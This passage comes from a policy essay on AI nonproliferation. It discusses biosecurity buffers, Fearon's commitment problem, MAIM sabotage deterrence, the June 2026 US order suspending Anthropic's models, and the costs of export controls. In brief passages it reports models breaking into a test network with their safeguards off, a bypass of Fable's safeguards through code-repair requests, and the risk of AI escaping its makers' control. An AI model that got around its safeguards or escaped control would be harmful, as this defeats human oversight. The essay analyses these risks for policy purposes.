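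The next head start began before many organisations had used the first. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the one Mythos Preview had taken over in April. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra dates from about September 2026, so at the recent lag of four to seven months, a similarly capable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027.

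Toner wanted defenders to have this kind of forecast. They know roughly what is coming and when, but they have less time than many large organisations need to replace a computer system.

### Why biology is harder

Software is an unusually favourable case for an adaptation buffer. The model that finds a flaw can help to repair it, and a company can send the repair to millions of machines within hours. Early access to a model that designs viruses gives defenders much less, because protecting people against a new virus takes far longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

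Defenders also cannot start on a vaccine until they know which virus the attacker has chosen, so their preparations have to work against many diseases. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better systems for detecting outbreaks, factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and research on drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Governments can buy masks within months, but scientists have looked for a universal flu vaccine for decades without success.

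Suppose that a good set of such defences takes five years to build, and that attackers get a dangerous model 7 months after it first appears. If work starts when the model appears, people are exposed for 53 months. Keeping the model from attackers for another year reduces that to 41 months, while starting the work three years earlier reduces it to 17. Half a year's delay may be enough to repair the most important software systems, but it covers only a small part of the time needed in biology, where an early start matters even more.

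That start is already late. Toner noted in 2025 that OpenAI considered its models "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, and concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun. If open-weight models trailed by about as much in biology as in other areas, the buffer ended within the year. The lag in biology may differ, since the usual estimates come from tests of general ability and hacking.

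Besides a model's advice, attackers still need genetic material, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the sequences of dangerous viruses. Such screening restricts a physical product, so cheaper AI alone does not weaken it. But it has the same weakness as a ban on publishing weights, because one supplier that doesn't check its orders may be enough to defeat it.

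The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to ban the release of expert-level virology models is therefore stronger than the rest of their nonproliferation plan. Defenders lose less when such a model stays private, because they could not quickly use it to protect everyone and vetted scientists would still have access. Rival states have reasons to agree, because an epidemic started by terrorists would spread across borders. The United States and Russia cooperated in a similar way after the Soviet collapse, when American money helped secure Russian nuclear and chemical material.

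Such a ban would also give only temporary protection. If training costs keep falling at the recent rate, a rich terrorist group might be able to train its own virology model within a few years, regardless of what the governments had agreed.

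## Could the pursuit of a lead bring on war or a reckless race?

Governments can agree to keep AI from terrorists because such an agreement threatens none of them, but one country's lead threatens its rivals. A government that expects to end up at the mercy of a stronger one may take more risks to catch up, sabotage the other side's data centres, or even start a war.

### The same argument in Beijing

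Any society can argue for a lead over its own adversaries. A Chinese strategist could accept all four steps of the case, with the United States as the adversary, and conclude that China should build advanced AI first and keep the Americans behind. Drexler feared in 1986 that Soviet leaders would see a secret Western project in much the same way.

This symmetry does not refute the argument, because the two sides may really differ. Anthropic believes that democracies would use the power better than dictatorships, and if that is right, the world is safer with democracies ahead. But the Chinese government acts on its own view of who is dangerous, so supporters of an American lead have to count its reaction among the policy's drawbacks, even if they think the reaction is unjustified.

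Chinese officials describe American controls as an attempt to hold their country down. In March 2023, five months after the first controls on AI chips, President Xi Jinping told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising "containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. The foreign ministry said in its Global AI Governance Initiative that October that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its political system. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

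In *The Plot Against China?* (2021), Wang Jisi, a professor at Peking University, wrote that in Chinese eyes the greatest threat to the country's security has long been American interference meant to change its political system. Some Chinese researchers also see little difference between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote a study of how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American power.

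Statements meant for foreign audiences are partly propaganda, and Beijing wanted self-reliance in technology before the controls began. For now, Beijing seems resentful but not desperate. None of these officials and scholars threatened to attack American AI. Michael Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest rather than a decisive defeat, and think using AI widely will matter as much as having the best model.

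Two governments can frighten each other even if both want only to be safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes another less safe, the second responds in kind, and both may end up worse off. Sarah Kreps applies the idea to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers from RAND on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kreps points out that governments can count each other's missiles but have no such visible measure of each other's AI. A model that repairs software can usually attack it too, and a government that can't tell a defensive capability from an offensive one will assume the worst.

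Withholding chips makes the dilemma worse because its purpose is to keep a rival behind, whereas a country may build better models for its own hospitals and factories.

### Why a rival might fight before it falls behind

Better information can ease the security dilemma, at least when neither side wants to attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described a different problem that remains even when both sides understand each other perfectly.

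Fearon asked why states go to war, since war destroys lives and wealth and there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and war would do each side damage worth a tenth of whatever is at stake. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, while an even split would give each 0.5. If neither side expected the odds to change, they would have no reason to fight.

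Now suppose the leading country is about to build an AI that will cut the rival's chance of winning to 20%. The leading country could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would not accept a settlement that gave the rival more than 0.3. The rival can get 0.4 by fighting now or at most 0.3 by waiting, so it attacks.

Both would be better off if the leading country promised the rival 0.45 for good. But once it had its AI, the leading country could get at least 0.7 by breaking that promise. No court or police force could stop it, and the rival knows this. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In general, if the rival's chance of winning will fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and war costs each side *c*, no promise short of a binding one will prevent an attack when

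*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 2*c*.

The rival in this example attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears invasion. Germany's leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep its word once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

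The leading country can sometimes prevent war by making concessions while the rival is still strong. Suppose a fraction *w* of everything at stake can be divided before the balance shifts, and the leading country gives all of it to the rival. The rival then gets *w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) at best, which reaches 0.4 when *w* is a seventh. A ten-year shift leaves time for such a bargain, but a shift of a few weeks may not. Fast self-improvement in AI would therefore make war more likely, both by enlarging the shift and by leaving less time to compensate the rival.

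Chips would be an obvious concession for the United States to make, but they are also a source of power. Fearon compares such cases to Finland in 1939, which refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. This led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism underlies both this problem and preventive war. Any chips that Washington sells to China in return for good behaviour likewise strengthen China for the next negotiation.

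### Could AI shift the balance that far?

The danger of war depends mostly on how far AI could shift the balance of power and how destructive a war would be. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a more than 50% chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking its promises, so it would have no outside reason to keep them.

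Thirty years after his first article, Fearon takes nearly the opposite view in the RAND collection. He argues that no AI is likely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea has only 7% of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons already make invading it far too dangerous.

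In terms of the example, Fearon thinks *c* is enormous for nuclear powers. If each side's losses from war equalled half of what is at stake instead of a tenth, fighting at even odds would be worth nothing to the rival, and it would prefer almost any settlement. His case against a premeditated nuclear war is convincing, but it is less reassuring about a limited attack on data centres, which might do the attacker very little harm.

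Karl Mueller, another contributor, thinks the facts may matter less than what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects AI to make its rival invincible may still attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. That advice is hard to follow when companies raise money by promising revolutionary technology and supporters of export controls make their case by stressing how decisive a lead could be.

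Mueller also suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to use faster. In that case China would gain more from spying than from sabotage. But this strategy works less well the harder American AI is to copy, so if the United States guarded its models and stopped distillation, it would lengthen its lead but also take away one of China's best reasons to wait.

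### Is it safer to go faster?

The contributors disagree most sharply about speed. Kreps argues that the years before AGI are the dangerous ones, because nobody knows how far the other side has got. She would shorten that period by developing AI quickly and fairly openly. She also expects AGI to help prevent wars by simulating crises and warning leaders how the other side might interpret their moves. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and armies in a hurry skip precautions, and a government that sees its rival make a sudden advance may have only weeks to decide whether to strike. Both sides' automated weapons might also escalate a clash before any human understood what was happening.

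Brundage has more evidence. He reports that outside testers used to have many months with some models before release, but in 2025 often had only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Kreps's argument works only if governments can follow each other's progress, and she concedes that a country betting on a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but progress in 2026 has been closer to Brundage's much shorter timetable.

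However, Brundage's examples of carelessness come from competition between American companies. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a long lead over China would let these companies be more cautious, if they chose to be. But Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace, and an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI is powerful enough to give one country military dominance, as supporters of a race often assume, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war, escape its makers' control and undermine democracy at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could rely on the other to hold back too.

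In Drexler's table of payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 95 to a country and seeking dominance alone is worth 100, so even a small risk can turn the race into a trust dilemma. Suppose that the winner has a probability *x* of losing control of its AI, and that this is as bad as losing the race, at −100. Racing alone is then worth

100(1 − *x*) − 100*x* = 100 − 200*x*,

which is less than 95 if *x* is above 2.5%. Many AI researchers would put the risk higher than that. But a country that expects its rival to race would still race too, so each needs some way to check on the other.

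### Sabotage instead of war

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that rivals would sabotage the AI project of any state close to dominance through AI. They could use hackers, saboteurs or, as a last resort, missiles. The three call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In the nuclear version a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first to stop a rival's AI from becoming a threat. If their prediction is right, a country can keep a moderate lead but can never safely turn it into a decisive one.

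Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives rough odds for each. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would attack, and delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Since each figure assumes that the earlier claims hold, the chance that all three do is

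0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that the conditions for successful deterrence make up most of the conditions for a very dangerous war.

Critics doubt that states could tell in time that a rival was close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can find chips and data centres much more easily than a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less computing than expected. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake that for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Closer spying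 would reduce both errors, but a spy who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. A leading country could add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A threat to do so would therefore lack credibility, but it could still keep both sides ready to attack at short notice.

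The third objection is that sabotage could fail or escalate. Suppose, in the earlier example, that later settlements simply match each side's chance of winning a war, so that waiting is worth 0.2 to the rival. A cyberattack that costs 0.05 and has an even chance of preventing the shift is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.3,

which is 0.1 better than waiting. But if nuclear war would cost the rival ten times everything at stake, a 1% risk of causing one cancels that gain. A cautious government would choose covert attacks that it could deny, and these are also the hardest to deter by threatening retaliation, as Mueller points out. They may not do enough damage to stop a determined country.

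Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so they had better agree on the rules. They name fully autonomous AI research as a trigger, and think it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. Sabotage would start small, and the early attacks would serve as a warning. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the power grid.

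The first part of this reply is fair, because a frightened government may attack whether or not anyone has published a theory about it. The comparison with the power grid is weaker. Everybody would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory could hand over its research to AI gradually and in private. Some American laboratories already use AI for a growing share of their work, and it would be hard to say when they crossed the line.

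MAIM also conflicts with the measures that protect a lead. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side's data centres stay visible and vulnerable. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security for AI laboratories, since a rival is reassured when it can spy on them and has less need for missile strikes when it can easily mount cyberattacks. But leaving a laboratory open to Chinese sabotage also makes it easier for China to steal its technology.

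Other RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not be worthwhile. Mazarr would combine resilience with a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI. His proposal is based on the expectation that progress will be gradual, which recent measurements support so far. The promise would be least reliable if progress suddenly became much faster, which is also when it would be most needed.

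### What could make a lead less threatening?

Patell and Guest recommend that the United States show restraint for its own safety, by deciding not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They also think restraint is easier than the commitment problem suggests, because a rival is never certain of the worst. To expect it, the rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that Americans would use it to crush other countries.

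In the earlier example, a small doubt can be enough to stop the rival from attacking. Waiting is worth 0.5 to the rival if the shift never happens or the leading country doesn't exploit it, and 0.2 if the leading country does exploit it. Fighting now is worth 0.4, so the rival attacks only if it thinks exploitation is more than one-third likely. A rival that gives each of the three beliefs a probability of 70%, assuming the earlier ones are true, puts the chance of exploitation at 34% and attacks. If American reassurances lower only the last belief to 60%, the chance falls to 29% and the rival waits.

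Promises alone may not achieve even this. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The first is that a penalty for breaking a promise must still hurt once the leading country is far richer and stronger, when fines and a bad reputation might seem trivial. The second is that new leaders may take over, or power may change the current ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 illustrates the second obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, but a later American president withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Fearon believes this contributed to Russia's decision to build Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

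Building the promise into the AI could bind future leaders. Delaney suggests that American models could have rules against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and against helping anyone build a successor without those rules. A rival would have good reason to doubt this promise, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model or keep a second one without the rules. The rival could believe it only if its own inspectors could examine the models and the training of their successors.

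Brundage disagrees about inspection with two other contributors to the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a nuclear inspector learns little about a country's other weapons, whereas an AI inspector might see algorithms and data used throughout its economy and army. They therefore consider an international inspectorate for AI unworkable, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or special chips. Brundage is more hopeful, since inspectors could count chips and ask each country to account for most of its computing power. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests technical benchmarks that would verify compliance without revealing how a system works. The cartel's markings would help with drones and missiles, but a rival worried about superintelligence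 also needs to know about civilian laboratories, so some version of Brundage's accounting seems necessary.

Sharing the benefits could also make waiting more attractive. If AI doubled the total to be divided, a 30% share would be worth 0.6 of today's total, more than the 0.4 the rival could get by fighting. But this helps only if the rival cares more about its wealth than its rank and trusts the leading country to keep sharing. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if either side misbehaves. Selling China access to American models would fit, though it would also make distillation easier.

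A leading country could also give up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to remove the motive for a preventive attack. The closest modern equivalent would be to avoid threatening the rival's nuclear deterrent. If the United States refrained from using AI to hunt Chinese submarines or build a national missile shield, China could rely partly on its own weapons instead of on American promises. The United States would keep its full lead in AI but forgo some of the military superiority that many supporters want the lead for.

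## What does withholding technology cost the society that does it?

A government that wants to keep AI from its adversaries has to control its own companies and citizens, because they make and sell the technology. These controls give officials new power at home. They may also slow research, reduce exporters' sales and shut out friendly countries along with hostile ones. Economists have measured the lost sales fairly well, but the evidence on the other effects comes mostly from individual cases.

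### Eighteen days in June

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

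Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic considered those flaws minor and said other public models could find them too. It had an interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its own account. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that officials were worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse such models.

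Two weeks later, a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

The order did little to help defenders. A ban on everyone delays defenders as long as it delays attackers, so it doesn't lengthen the defenders' head start. At best, the order gave Anthropic and the government time to examine the safeguards.

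The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted its own published opinions. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

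### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer a test in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect, rather than harm that has occurred, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists.
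2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking through unilateral action, such as an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention with all three features can still be right, but it needs a stronger justification. The June order had all three, because nobody had shown that the bypass had led to any harm, the burden fell on a company and its customers, and one department acted by private letter. Chip export controls have the first two features, but the Commerce Department mostly issues them as public rules under an act of Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan consider these controls a modest measure.

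Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about the controls that would follow. Because chip controls do not stop criminals from downloading models, a government determined to succeed would have to license each new model, ban open weights and perhaps restrict where researchers may go. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of denial to say in advance which of these measures they would accept. Supporters who want only a short delay can answer easily, unlike those who want denial to last.

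The US government has moved some way towards licensing. In August it reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The example is hypothetical. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

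The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, replies that companies were already giving trusted defenders early access, and that the government needs the same access to protect the economy and critical infrastructure. That is a good argument for letting officials see a model early, but not for keeping the rules secret.

### What closed research loses

Encryption is the best-documented case of a government restricting software on security grounds. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, publish an encryption program and the paper describing it. Lawfare reports that Bernstein sued and won, because a court held that the program and the paper were protected speech. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Longer restrictions would probably have delayed both, though nobody can say by how much.

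Supporters of denial can fairly reply that people can learn from reading source code but almost nothing from reading model weights, which are a list of a trillion numbers. Useful work can also continue with a restricted model. Anthropic's partners, for example, found thousands of software flaws with a model that the public could not use.

A society that withholds technology loses outside scrutiny of it. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the June order barred foreign safety institutes along with everyone else abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such exclusions weaken the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. Under the secret framework, outsiders can't tell which dangers the government tests for. If companies built something harmful, "we wouldn't know",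 as Aya Ibrahim says in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. A writer at Semafor suspects that the government has no developed testing method yet, in which case the secrecy conceals weak testing.

Withholding technology can also make the adversary harder to observe. In the 2010s, the United States often sanctioned Chinese laboratories after they announced new supercomputers, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the main international ranking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that chip controls may have encouraged further secrecy, although it did not find that its own coverage had suffered.

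### The cost to exporters

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to American companies when the US government puts one of their Chinese customers on an export control list, comparing them with similar firms in the same industry that had no such customer. The suppliers' shares lost 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, an average of $857 million per firm and $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, according to a summary by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes tighter chip controls.

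The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar spillover from the 2014 controls on Russia. Affected firms sold less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

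These studies show that export controls hurt exporters, but they don't show that the controls slow innovation. The suppliers in the first study did not significantly cut their capital spending, and most of the data predate the controls on AI chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a separate study of thirty firms, which it attributes to the Washington think tank CSIS, that found no harm to innovation. The losses are also small compared with the value of today's chip industry. Nvidia alone lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, before the board reinstated him.

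Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that foreign companies on the main American trade blacklist also lose revenue, staff and assets. Supporters of the restrictions would accept a loss at home in return for a larger one abroad, but neither set of figures measures how much security the restrictions provide.

A complete break with China would cost far more. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean, European and Taiwanese companies would together gain $50 billion of business, and Chinese companies only $9 billion. The estimate covers all chips, so it is a poor guide to the cost of withholding only the best AI chips. But it shows that an ally's companies could profit if the ally stayed out of American controls, which might make it hesitate to join.

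*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes controls as a tax on the companies that create the lead. In 1960 the US government paid for 65% of American research and development, so it could restrict a company's exports and still be its most important customer. By 2024 it paid for 19%. Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Those companies now have strong reasons to lobby against controls, and Bloomfield and Gordon think this is why American policy keeps changing.

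Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing China costs Nvidia little in the short run, because it can sell every chip it makes, but they argue that companies plan research around the market they expect in later years. They propose a tax credit for research at the affected companies. If a chipmaker lost $10 billion in sales and would have spent a fifth of that on research, a credit that produced $2 billion of extra research would protect the lead at a fifth of the cost of replacing the sales. Shareholders would still lose money, so they would still have a reason to lobby.

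Losses from retaliation are harder to estimate. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales to it of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which are used in magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year, so China had used its rare earth controls to get an American restriction temporarily lifted. Before withholding technology, a country should check what its adversary could withhold in return.

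### Allies and countries on the wrong list

Early in June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. Days later, the American order took it away. The first organisations to get the model back were all American. Chatham House warns that a proposed scheme for "trusted partners" among the G7 will increase fears elsewhere of a gap between countries with access to such models and those without. A country outside the scheme would face the same hackers with weaker defences.

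In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers with different access to chips, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. The November 2026 licence rule for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), takes the same country-based approach more narrowly. Law-abiding hospitals and universities in those countries may now have to wait for permission to buy chips because smugglers used other organisations there.

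Countries that fear being cut off may look for other suppliers. In the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), Ron Wright, who co-founded a coalition of AI businesses, says that Chinese cloud companies have committed about $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027 and often charge much less than American ones. His members want to sell abroad, so we would expect him to oppose ceding markets, but the risk of losing customers is real. A customer who has seen Washington switch off a model worldwide has good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, which nobody can switch off.

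Supporters reply that allies also benefit from the American lead, and that controls fail without allies' cooperation. For example, Crosignani and colleagues note that Chinese companies bought more machines from the Dutch company ASML after the American controls began, until the Dutch government agreed to restrict the machines' export years later. This is a reason to consider allies early when planning controls.

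### Who decides who is an adversary?

In the United States, the executive branch makes most decisions about who is denied technology, and its criteria have widened. The Commerce Department began its main blacklist in 1997 to stop foreign organisations from building weapons of mass destruction. It can now list anyone whose activities run against American national security or foreign policy interests. Acting against American foreign policy is a much looser standard than being likely to harm the country. Crosignani and colleagues counted 732 Chinese entities across this and two related lists, including 235 universities and institutes.

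Commercial interests also affect who gets the technology. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the government had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

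Meanwhile the same government was treating Anthropic, an American company, as a security risk. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to serve the military, on the grounds that its products were essential. Days later, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using those products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

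Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that this was unlawful retaliation for criticism. The government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. Lin wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) highlights this passage.

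The government had a better argument than the one it lost on. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so a company should not have a veto over military decisions. Lin's ruling is consistent with this, because the Defense Department can still buy from someone else. But that also means one company's refusal cannot prevent an abuse if a competitor will do the work.

### If the leader becomes abusive

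The case for a lead assumes that the leader will use its power better than its adversary would, and that this will stay true under later governments. Suppose each new government has a 5% chance of turning advanced AI against its own people. Over five governments, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If three independent checks, such as courts, a legislature and a free press, each stop half of such attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. Real checks are not independent, because a government that controls the legislature can often choose the judges too.

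Successfully withholding technology makes an abusive leader more dangerous, because nobody else has comparable technology to resist with. Strict enforcement also gives that leader the means of surveillance, since officials who can search every laboratory for forbidden AI can also search for dissidents. Drexler rejected a worldwide version of such policing in 1986.

### Which checks would help?

Proposals usually start with legislation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with clear, public standards. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) would build free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether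 weights count as speech.

A congressional override would be a limited check, because Congress would normally need the president's signature to cancel the president's own order, or a two-thirds vote in both houses without it. An expiry date works better because the order lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. Open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months in hacking, so banning one model for its hacking skills achieves little once they catch up. Six months would be a reasonable limit for such a ban. Defences against biological weapons take longer to prepare, so a restriction on a virology model might reasonably last longer, with regular renewal.

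Courts have a mixed record on speed. Judge Lin suspended the action against Anthropic within about a month, but her final judgment took six months. Even then, a second designation under another law stayed in force while a different court considered it. A legal-technology company sued over the June order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later, before any court had ruled on its legality. Courts can also do little about a secret order unless the company that receives it tells someone.

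Independent review could show whether chip controls help the United States more than they hurt it. congress.wiki's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would require the State Department, working with Commerce and the intelligence agencies, to publish a data-driven report within 360 days on how the controls have affected China's armed forces, Chinese AI and American competitiveness. Commerce runs the controls it would help assess, so an outside auditor with the same data would be more credible.

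These checks mainly protect Americans. A ministry in Brussels or a hospital in Brazil has no representation in Congress and little prospect of challenging an export order in an American court. Foreign governments have more influence when they control something Washington needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. Most countries have nothing comparable, so they would have to negotiate guaranteed access before they came to depend on American models.
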